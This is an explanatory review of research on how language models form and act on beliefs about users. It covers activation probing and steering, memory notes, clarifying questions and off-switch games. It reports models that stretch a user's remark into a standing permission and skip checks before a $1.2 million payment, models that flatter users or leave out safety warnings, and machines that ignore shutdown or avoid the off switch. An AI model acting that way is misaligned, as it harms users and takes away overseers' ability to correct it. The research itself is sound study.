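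That 46% depends on β, a setting in the softmax rule that Tsvilodub and colleagues used to turn the Assistant's expected utilities into probabilities. They set β to 1. Suppose three flights have expected utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. At β = 1, their probabilities are 44%, 32% and 24%. At β = 4, they are 72%, 22% and 7%, although the belief about the traveller is the same. A β of 4 matched both models best.

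The models were so decisive probably because each training example gave one flight as the answer and didn't show how close the others came.

The models can be more decisive than the Assistant without being overconfident. The Assistant's favoured flight is right 81% of the time, so 46% would be too low an estimate of its chance of being right. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, the Bayes-trained Gemma was right about the traveller 76% of the time and the answer-trained one 61%. If those figures hold for these conversations too, the Bayes-trained model's average confidence was about right and the answer-trained model was overconfident by 11 percentage points. Matching averages don't prove that the Bayes-trained model is calibrated, but learning to copy best guesses didn't make it almost certain every time, as it could have.

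### Reading the belief

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the traveller's preferences from the activations. For each flight feature, the probe assigns a probability to each of the five possible weights, and they measured the KL divergence between this distribution and the exact posterior. The probes recovered nothing useful from roughly the first 15 of the model's 42 layers. Between layers 15 and 25, the divergence for the belief after four rounds fell to 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the answer-trained one. A uniform distribution would have scored about 0.66.

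The same kind of probe recovered almost nothing from the untrained model, although the conversations were the same. This answers part of the objection to probe scores, because a probe that only detected the wording should have worked on the untrained model too.

The decoded beliefs were too confident when the traveller was erratic. In one set of conversations, three of the traveller's choices were random, so the exact posterior was spread out. The belief decoded from the Bayes-trained model was much narrower, with a divergence of 0.58 from that posterior. Flattening the decoded belief cut the divergence to 0.06, so the probe seems to have ranked the possible preferences well but exaggerated the differences between them. The researchers suspect the error comes from the probes, which were trained only on consistent travellers. If it comes from the model instead, the model is overconfident about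 the users whose behaviour is hardest to interpret.

Surprisingly, choice probabilities were no better in conversations where the decoded belief was more accurate. The probes therefore couldn't show whether the belief influenced the choice.

### Implanting a belief

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by changing the belief and checking whether the recommendation changed to match. For a preference such as liking long flights, they averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant held that belief most strongly. They blended this average in equal parts with the model's own activations across eight layers, from where the traveller's fourth choice appears through the next 32 tokens.

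The correct response was whatever the Bayesian Assistant would recommend if it became certain of the implanted preference. In 31 to 38% of conversations, this meant switching to another flight. The researchers averaged the success rate on conversations where the model should switch with the rate on those where it shouldn't, so a model that never switched would score 0.5.

The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77. The answer-trained model scored 0.52 according to the main text and 0.54 in the detailed results, so the implant had almost no useful effect on it. Random changes of the same size barely altered the Bayes-trained model's recommendations, which suggests that the implant's content caused the effect. When that model failed to follow the implant, it usually kept its old recommendation, and when it switched, it picked the correct flight about 84% of the time.

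Stronger implants had more effect. In a trial with one preference, the Bayes-trained model made 44% of the required switches when the implant made up a quarter of the blend, 82% when it made up half, and 96% when it replaced the activations completely. Unnecessary switches also rose, from 5% to 24%. This fits a graded belief, though the belief could also be all-or-nothing, with a weak implant only sometimes producing it.

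The comparison isn't entirely fair to the answer-trained model. The researchers chose the layers, the number of tokens and the strength to suit the Bayes-trained model, and the other model might encode its belief elsewhere.

### Why a readable belief can have no effect

The implant worked best in the middle layers, where the belief first becomes readable. It had no effect in the upper layers, although probes could still read the belief there.

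The implant probably came too late. A language model keeps separate activations for each token, and information passes from earlier tokens to later ones only through a mechanism called *attention*. The implant changes the activations around the traveller's fourth choice, but the model produces its recommendation at the end of the conversation. Once the final token has received the information used for the recommendation, changing the earlier activations makes no difference, even if they still contain a copy of the belief.

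Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar pattern in image models that count objects. In the last layers, the count could still be read from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but changing those parts had little effect, apparently because attention no longer passed the count on. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read, but changes affected the answer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the best layer for reading an emotion was 7 to 10 layers away from the best layer for changing it in three models that handle text, images and sound. Researchers who choose a layer because a probe works well there may be editing the wrong one.

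In the flight task, too, changing a single token in a single layer did nothing, which suggests that the belief is spread out. The researchers also blocked some of the attention between rounds. The model's agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 56% when it could use only the latest feedback, as if it carried a running belief from round to round, but only to 68% when it could look back at all the earlier choices together. The Bayes-trained model therefore seems to rely more on gathering the evidence again for each recommendation than on updating a stored posterior.

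### From belief to choice

A model could use its belief badly. To calculate a flight's expected utility, the Bayesian Assistant multiplies the flight's value on each feature by the average weight of that feature under its belief, then adds the results. Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the same calculation to the beliefs their probes read from each model. The table shows how often the model's own choice and the calculated choice each matched the Assistant's. It also covers two other model families.

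| Model | Training | Own choice | Calculated from its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayes | 84% | 86% |
| | Answers | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bayes | 83% | 86% |
| | Answers | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayes | 73% | 80% |
| | Answers | 68% | 74% |

For Gemma, the calculation added two percentage points to the Bayes-trained model but nine to the answer-trained one. The answer-trained model therefore held information about the traveller that it didn't use. Using the same calculation for both models narrowed the gap between them from 15 points to 8, so about half the gap seems to come from the answer-trained model's worse beliefs and half from its worse use of them.

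Swapping the two models' beliefs supports this. When the researchers implanted the Bayes-trained model's beliefs in the answer-trained model, its score on the implant test rose from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below the Bayes-trained model's 0.77. The opposite swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score to 0.61. Part of that drop may have occurred because one model's activations don't quite fit the other, but that can't explain why the answer-trained model scored higher with the other model's beliefs than with its own.

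Llama behaved much like Gemma, although implants had less effect on it. For Qwen, results on the implant test were near chance, and the calculation helped both versions about equally. The evidence that Bayesian training teaches a model to use its beliefs therefore comes mainly from two of the three families.

The flight task also can't show whether a model uses its uncertainty, because expected utility here depends only on the average weight. Suppose one model is certain that a traveller doesn't care about price, and another thinks it equally likely that the traveller strongly prefers high prices or strongly prefers low ones. The average weight on price is zero for both models, so they should recommend the same flight. Only the second would have a reason to ask the traveller about price, but the task doesn't allow questions.

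### Context as evidence, steering as a prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used Bayes' rule to predict how changing a model's activations and prompt together affects its behavior. They studied the character a model adopts, not its beliefs about the user. For example, they gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no questions with the answers a psychopath might give, then measured the probability that it would answer the next question like one. They also *steered* the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations.

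Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so the logarithms add up:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the prior log odds that the model adopts the character, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour. An α between 0 and 1 means each new example counts for less than the one before. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so the researchers describe it as a change to the prior.

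Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. After 25 examples, the log odds are −1, so the model answers in character 27% of the time, rising to 50% after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would raise the rate after 25 examples to 73% and lower the halfway point to 16 examples. A small change in the log odds can have a large effect near the halfway point and almost none far from it.

The formula's predictions for new steering strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and it predicted the halfway point almost as well (0.97). It did equally well overall on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But the formula was fitted to average behaviour, and very strong steering pushed the answers back towards chance.

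In the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried adding a fixed pattern, as Bigelow and colleagues had done, but the Bayes-trained model scored at most 0.59, compared with 0.77 for blending. The account above may explain the difference, because adding a pattern shifts the prior but leaves four rounds of contrary evidence in place, whereas blending also overwrites part of that evidence. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers used different strengths and numbers of tokens for the two methods.

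Bigelow and colleagues took the probability of answering in character as the model's belief, so the formula can't reveal a gap between belief and action. If they had studied the answer-trained flight model, they would have seen its choices but missed that it had better information than those choices reflected.

### What reasoning changes

The flight models answered immediately, but newer models often write out their reasoning first. In the game with four buttons, Guiomar and colleagues separately measured the losses from pressing uninformative buttons and from drawing the wrong conclusion from the lights. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor presses by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models lost an average of 2.9 points through wrong conclusions and 5.1 through poor presses. People lost more through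 wrong conclusions (5.8 points) than through poor presses (1.5).

The best strategy in this game is always to press the available button most likely to be the unusual one, so the same belief should guide both the presses and the final answer. When GPT-5 reasoned at length in 15-round games, the button it finally named had an average posterior probability of 80% of being the unusual one, but the buttons it pressed averaged only 61%. Part of the difference arises because the game sometimes blocked the best button, but people faced the same restriction and followed the best strategy more closely.

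Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a softmax rule to the final answers, with a sharpness parameter that works much like β. Weak models had values close to zero, as if their answers did not depend on the evidence, and reasoning usually raised the value. Differences in sharpness accounted for 63% of the variation in how much models lost through wrong conclusions.

Low sharpness could mean that a model ignores a good belief or has no useful one. The researchers therefore looked at the activations of gpt-oss-20b in an example game where the evidence first favoured button C and then A. With extended reasoning, the activations moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A a few rounds after the evidence changed, but with little reasoning they stayed near the C pattern. In this game, the model with little reasoning seems to have failed to update its belief, rather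 than ignored a good one. The researchers didn't change the activations, so they can't say whether these patterns caused the choices.

In a maze with a key and a locked door, the same model did show signs of not acting on its beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into the wall anyway. They also measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the model's decoded belief. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the decoded belief became vaguer.

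The figure before reasoning is unreliable, because the researchers had to infer what the model valued from its moves, and their estimate predicted only 29% of new moves when guessing would get 25%. Their interventions give clearer results. Steering the activations produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random change. But inserting a sentence recommending the model's second choice into its reasoning changed its preferred move every time if its confidence was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if its confidence was at least 95%. For models that reason in writing, editing the text may therefore be a better way to change a belief than steering the activations.

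### Would larger models do better?

The models tested on the flight task have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones can behave differently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that when Gemma 4 31B answered a simple inference problem without reasoning, it favoured the right hypothesis but divided the remaining probability incorrectly among the others. When it reasoned first, it gave the exact posterior.

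*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's belief, could predict its answers to 16 differently worded questions about the same case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The cases concerned kidney disease, a game with hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the number ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent. For instance, they often needed a higher probability to act when the same decision was presented as a bet.

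This suggests that the gap between belief and action shrinks as models improve. But none of these decisions depended on what a user wanted, and consistent answers don't show that the belief is correct. The flight task provides a correct belief to compare against, but only for simulated travellers with fixed preferences.

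## When do assistants act on an overconfident picture of the user?

An assistant acts on an overconfident picture of the user only if it gives some claim about the user more probability than the evidence supports, and would have acted differently with the right probability. A bad decision doesn't prove this. The answer-trained flight model, for example, had better information about the traveller than its choices reflected. An assistant may also have a sound belief about the user but follow an instruction or a habit, or it may never have seen the relevant evidence. Most experiments on assistants' mistakes about users record only what the assistant did, so whether they show overconfidence depends heavily on what the researchers compared it with.

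### Answering before the request is complete

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user explains a request bit by bit. They took tasks with known answers, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a maths problem, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs ready if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn. If the user mentions the melting last, an assistant that answers too early will say three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour.

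Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 90% when the models got the whole request at once and 65% when a small language model, playing the user, gave it to them in pieces. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations. The scoring didn't directly penalize early guesses, since a conversation continued after a wrong answer and ended as soon as the assistant gave a right one, so the harm came from what happened after the guess. Laban and colleagues report that models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed full solutions too soon, and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. When the request came in pieces, the models' best attempts at each task were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot.

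The same problem appears in newer tests. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gave ten models multi-step questions. When the models had no documents to consult, their average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.230 to 0.190 if the question came in pieces. This is a 17% relative drop, compared with 28% in the original study, but the tasks are too different to show whether models have improved.

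This may be habit rather than overconfidence. A calibrated assistant should realize that someone who asks when Jay will be ready, and says nothing else, has probably left something out. But it could realize this and still answer, because it was trained to respond to every message with a full solution. *Found in Conversation* (2026) makes habit more plausible. It trained five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, partly to hold back their answers in early turns, and this largely closed the gap. The models needed little training to learn to wait, as one would expect if the main problem was when they answered.

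Researchers could test whether an assistant is overconfident about the user by asking it, after the first message, how likely the user is to add something that changes the answer. If it gives a probability of 90% and answers anyway, it isn't overconfident about the user. They could also delete the assistant's earlier answers just before the last turn. If its score then recovers, it was relying too much on those answers. If not, it probably has trouble combining facts from different messages.

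### From a to-do file to a payment run

An assistant with memory can carry a mistaken assumption into later conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note for its memory. In a new session, it was given that note and a very different task, such as sending out a $1.2 million payment run. On a ten-point scale of how much was at stake, a model acting as judge gave the chores a median rating of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

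In 200 of the later tasks, the model could find a reason to ask the user before going ahead if it looked around. In another 100, it could have found the problem by running its own check. The study covers five Claude models and GPT-5.6, and compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in most detail. Without memory, these two skipped the necessary step less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it 66 to 81% of the time, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 35 to 58%.

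The near-zero rate without memory shows that the tasks weren't too hard. *MemTrapBench* (2026) uses the same control for reasoning problems. If a model finds the factorial needed for an arithmetic puzzle when it has no memory, but misses it after reading a history of earlier problems, the history caused the mistake. Liang and colleagues also put each note directly into the new session, so the models can't have failed to retrieve it.

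A more plausible alternative explanation is that the model is obeying the note. One Sonnet note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model that reads this and sends the payment is following its instructions, and the mistake was in writing the note. To separate errors in writing the note from errors in acting on it, the researchers gave some models the original conversation instead. The conversation shows that the user was talking about a to-do file, so a model that still skips the check has itself stretched the permission too far. Sonnet and Opus did so in 10 to 60% of cases. For single actions, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as conversations did. When the task was to carry out a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, several models took about as many unsafe actions with the conversation as with the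 note.

Other results are hard to explain as the model doing what the user said. Some users never mentioned confirmation and only told the model to prioritize speed "here". Only 32 of 575 notes tied that instruction to the task at hand, and Sonnet acted unsafely in 51 to 57% of the tasks where it should have asked. Other users did waive confirmation, but they had asked only not to be interrupted, and the models also skipped checks that wouldn't have interrupted anyone.

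This looks like overconfidence, since the models treated one remark about a chore as a lasting fact about the user. On a five-level scale of how much a permission covers, 93% of 599 notes went beyond the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. But broader notes didn't consistently lead to more unsafe actions, and the researchers didn't measure how sure the models were. Suppose a model loses one point for checking and 10,000 for a misdirected payment. Skipping the check is worthwhile only if the model is more than 99.99% sure that the payment is fine. A model that skips it when 95% sure, and right to be, isn't overconfident but is ignoring the stakes, as models did when they answered factual questions despite heavy penalties for errors. Asking a model with the same note how likely this user is to want a check before a large payment would help to show whether it is overconfident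 or ignoring the stakes.

### Is it flattery?

Liang and colleagues also studied notes about feedback. Some users described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness. With notes from these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's poem over a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. Other users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Applying preferences too widely would explain both mistakes, while simple flattery would explain only the first, although one could argue that harsh feedback is a way of pleasing users who asked for it.

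Researchers testing for flattery need to vary user pressure separately from evidence. An assistant should change its view when a user mentions something informative, even in passing, but hardly at all when the user just repeats a claim more forcefully. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) describes models that give in to a confident user and then don't revise when real evidence arrives. Measuring only how often a model changes its view would miss this, because the two errors can cancel out.

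### When a true preference doesn't apply

An accurate note about a user can still lead an assistant to the wrong answer. In one example from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a user who likes food so spicy that it numbs the mouth asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. The assistant should suggest something very hot if the user is eating alone, but something milder if the user is sharing with a person who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs of situations, with the same preference and question in both.

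Lu and colleagues first had eight models choose from four replies: one that followed the preference, two that set it aside and one that was off topic. Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing suitable replies in both situations for 66% of pairs, and Grok 4.6 did worst, with 24%. Choosing at random would succeed for 12.5%. The models then wrote their own answers, which another model judged. They applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs and answered both suitably in 4 to 18%. These figures exclude pairs with a hedged answer, such as one dish for eating alone and another for company, so they may make the models look slightly worse than they were.

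For example, one user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn's house coffee, but in its own answer it told the user to "skip the urn" and get coffee at another shop later.

Overconfidence about the preference doesn't explain this well, because the same model could pick out the better answer. Even in pairs where a model chose correctly both times, the answers it wrote itself applied the preference in both situations 72 to 92% of the time. As in the flight task, some of the errors arise when the model acts on its belief. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a remembered preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that a preference can be true without being applicable, the share of pairs in which it applied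 the preference in both situations fell from 71% to 54%.

However, the four replies may have reminded the models of an option they wouldn't have considered. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) avoids this with a prompt that asks a model to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" before it answers. A model that writes "Apply" for the shared noodles has misjudged the situation, while one that writes "Suppress" but still recommends extra chillies has judged it correctly and failed to act on that judgement.

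Poor retrieval can also look like overconfidence. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants could learn how a user wants them to behave, such as whether to ask before acting. They modelled four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and gave each one 14 preferences for work and 14 for private life. The assistants had to learn these from the users' reactions over 99 sessions. Memory systems that search for relevant entries did no better than no memory, because they rarely found the right preference in time. An assistant that bothers one of these users with questions may therefore just be following its default behaviour. A memory kept in files improved accuracy, but the assistants then applied preferences from work to private life or the reverse.

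In this benchmark, users had the same preference at work and in private life in 38 of 56 cases (about 68%), so carrying a preference over from one setting to the other was often correct. An assistant that knew only one of the two preferences would be right to expect the other to match with a probability of about 68%. It would be overconfident if it acted as though the match were certain.

### Missing a change that nobody stated

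People's preferences also change, often without them saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion but comes to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, an assistant that replies with more questions is acting on a preference she expressed earlier but no longer holds.

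The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. The assistant chooses which of five replies suits the user now. In 59% of the questions, a life event has changed the relevant preference, and a reply that fits the old one is usually one of the options. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations, so the reply that would suit most people is usually wrong.

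These scores alone are weak evidence that models keep using outdated preferences. On average, 29% of wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors must have other causes.

In a more informative control on 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations, so the models didn't have to search through months of chat. They got 27% and 58% right, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised these figures by 22 and 11 points. Poor retrieval therefore can't explain the whole failure. People could usually infer the change from the old preference and the conversation about the event. A majority of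 three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. But GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time when the user had stated the change, so it had some difficulty besides inferring it.

It isn't obvious how much a life event should change an assistant's beliefs about a user's preferences. In one 13-week study, 160 people rated six related preferences before and after something they had planned to do. Only 17.5% of 470 events led to large changes in two to five of those preferences. After a typical event, an assistant that assumes the old preference still holds will usually be right, but it should become less sure, especially if the event is as significant as becoming a chief executive. Because the benchmark records only the chosen reply, a model that gives the old preference 40% and the new one 35% gets the same score as one that is certain nothing has changed. Asking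 for a probability for each of the five replies would distinguish them.

The order of the conversation may matter too. *When Context Changes* (2026) used dialogues in which a user changes a preference, for instance from vegan to Mediterranean meals. In some of them, the user later says they are "still thinking about" the old choice when comparing options. A model that then gives the outdated answer may be favouring whatever it read last, which has nothing to do with confidence. But the user might be wavering, so giving the old preference a little more weight could be reasonable. A later mention of a friend's vegan restaurant would better test the effect of position, because it doesn't suggest that the user is reconsidering.

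### Leaving out the warning

An assistant can also act on its picture of the user by leaving something out. For *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) wrote 100 everyday scenarios with a language model's help. In one, the assistant knows that the user has an attached garage, and the user asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer must warn about carbon monoxide. Cahyono then added one line to the assistant's memory saying the user prefers short, simple answers. Two other models judged the results.

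| Model | Missed something critical, no preference stored | Missed something critical, preference stored | Made the user's choice for them, preference stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

With the preference stored, 78 to 96% of the answers that missed something critical gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who doesn't know the assistant made an assumption can't correct it.

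Short answers can include warnings. With the same preference stored, Gemini once answered the generator question in 23 words and still told the user to keep the generator at a distance. But because the user asked for short answers, lack of space may still explain some of the missing warnings. To find out how much, researchers could impose the same word limit as a formatting rule, without mentioning the user. If the warnings disappear just as often, the assistant's picture of the user isn't responsible.

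The last column of the table is harder to attribute to length. It covers 20 questions where the right choice depends on the user's priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy. When no preference for short answers was stored, only 0 to 3% of the models' answers picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the preference stored, Gemini told a user with two young children to take the train to Edinburgh, and gave the carbon footprint as its first reason. An assistant that names one option has to assume what the user's priorities are, and a preference for short answers is not evidence of them.

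In another condition, the assistants had to infer the trait themselves. During an unrelated chat, for example about setting up a television, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78 to 100% of cases, usually as a general fact about the person. Their later answers on other topics missed critical information 3 to 14 percentage points more often than answers without any earlier chat. Much of this increase may come from having had an earlier conversation at all. When Cahyono used the same chat without the remark as the baseline, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek (8 points).

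Cahyono also tried two remedies in a harder version of the test, where the assistant remembered the user as anxious and fond of brevity, and the user asked it to keep the answer simple. The first remedy was an instruction never to leave out important information and to say when details were missing. It reduced Gemini's silent omissions from 54% to 5% of answers, but the share of answers lacking something critical fell only from 68% to 58%, so the instruction mostly produced disclaimers. The second remedy had the model list the points the user must know before it saw the user's profile, and then write the answer. This restored more of the missing content in four of the five models.

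The list could also help test for overconfidence. After writing it, the model could see the user's profile and estimate how likely this user is to want each point. If it gives the carbon monoxide warning a 95% chance but leaves it out of the answer, it is putting brevity ahead of its own estimate of what the user wants. If it gives the warning a 10% chance, it has badly misjudged the user, since people who like short answers still want to know about deadly risks.

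## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

An assistant that isn't sure what its user wants can ask, but a question takes up the user's time, and the answer may not change what the assistant does. Two quantities describe what a question could achieve. *Expected information gain* (EIG) is the average reduction in uncertainty that the answer would bring. *Value of information* (VoI) is the average improvement in the outcome of acting:

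EIG = H(belief now) − Σ P(answer) × H(belief after that answer)

VoI = Σ P(answer) × (expected utility of the best action after that answer) − (expected utility of the best action now)

Both sums run over the answers the user might give.

### Two bookings on Friday

Suppose a user types "cancel Friday's booking" and has two bookings that day, one at a restaurant and one at a hotel. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance the user means the restaurant and a 30% chance they mean the hotel. Cancelling the right booking is worth 1. If the assistant asked which one the user means, the user would answer correctly. The table shows how much that answer is worth in three versions of this example.

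| Version | Best guess now | After the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the wrong booking is worth 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Cancelling the wrong booking costs 5 | −0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| One cancellation covers both bookings | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer yields 0.88 bits of information in all three versions, so the assistant can't tell from information gain that the question is important in the second and pointless in the third. The value of 1.8 applies if the assistant has to cancel one of the bookings. If it could also leave both bookings alone, for a utility of 0, the answer would be worth 1.

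Unreliable answers can also provide information that has no value. Suppose the user is distracted and names the wrong booking three times in ten. If they say "the table", the probability of the table rises to 84%. If they say "the room", the two bookings become equally likely. The assistant can do no better than cancel the table in either case, so the answer provides 0.10 bits of information on average without improving the assistant's choice.

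If asking takes no time or effort, an assistant should never expect the answer to leave it worse off, because it can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes a proof of this well-known result. The proof assumes that asking changes only what the assistant knows, and that users answer the way the assistant expects. An assistant that misreads the answer can choose a worse action than it would have without asking.

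An assistant calculates both quantities from its own belief, so overconfidence makes questions look less useful than they are. Suppose the right cancellation is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking leaves the user 0.1 worse off. If the assistant is 95% sure the user means the table when it should be 70% sure, it values the answer at 0.05 and doesn't ask. The answer was really worth 0.3, so skipping the question loses 0.2 on average. Underconfidence does less harm here. An assistant that is 70% sure when it should be 95% sure asks the question and loses only 0.05, because the answer is worth 0.05 and asking takes away 0.1.

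Higher stakes can lead an assistant to ask even when it is somewhat overconfident. If the wrong cancellation means a loss of 5, the assistant that is 95% sure values the answer at 0.3, which is still far too low but enough to make it ask. If it were 99.9% sure, it would value the answer at 0.006, skip the question and lose 1.7 on average.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a person and a machine as players in a game where both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what they want. Researchers now call these *assistance games*. The shared reward gives the machine a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it.

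In one of their examples, a person and then a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items, while the robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was simply doing what was best for her would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot would conclude that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own items but gain 4.1 on the robot's. What the robot should learn from her choice therefore depends on whether she is working or teaching, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise stresses that the robot's belief update depends on the whole strategy it attributes to the person.

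*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or block it. Waiting works like asking a question, because the person's decision shows whether the action is good for them.

In the version of the booking example where a wrong cancellation is worth −5, cancelling the table at once is worth −0.8 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the cancellation and waits, the user allows it in the 70% of cases where it is right and blocks it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.7. An assistant that was certain what the user wanted would gain nothing by waiting.

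A machine should defer less to someone who makes many mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. User mistakes also make overconfidence more dangerous. Suppose the user wrongly allows or blocks one proposal in ten. Waiting is then worth 0.48 to an assistant that is 70% sure, so it should still wait. An assistant that is 99% sure expects 0.94 from acting and 0.89 from waiting, so it cancels the table without checking. If the right probability was 70%, it loses 1.28 on average compared with waiting.

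In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine deferred more as its uncertainty grew, but it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### When the machine's model of the person is wrong

The argument for deferring assumes that the machine has a sensible set of hypotheses about what the person wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how the argument can fail when that assumption is false. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the machine calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

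The faulty machine assigns some probability to each of the two values, but both are higher than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the person tells it. Similarly, the assistant has no reason to ask when one cancellation covers both bookings. In 5% of all cases, the risky option is worth −50 to the person the faulty machine meets. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5 points, more than the 2 points anyone can win.

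Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to follow it. If the designers program the machine to obey that instruction regardless of its beliefs, the person can get an average of 0.9. But in another version of the game, the machine avoids the situation where the instruction works. Carey concludes that uncertainty about the person's goals can't replace a working off switch.

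*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tested less extreme errors. Its simulated robot received orders from an imperfect person, estimated from them what the person wanted, and then obeyed or did something it considered better. With the right model of the person, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys. But when the model left out features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it obey more often than necessary, though it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. An assistant's designers should therefore include too many possible reasons for a request rather than too few.

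Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the model is good, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Carey replies that a machine that detects one kind of error is still exposed to the others.

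More uncertainty does not always make a machine more willing to defer. *The Off-Switch Game*'s simple account no longer holds when the person and the machine each know things the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes cases in which giving the person more information, or giving the machine less, makes the machine defer less often.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

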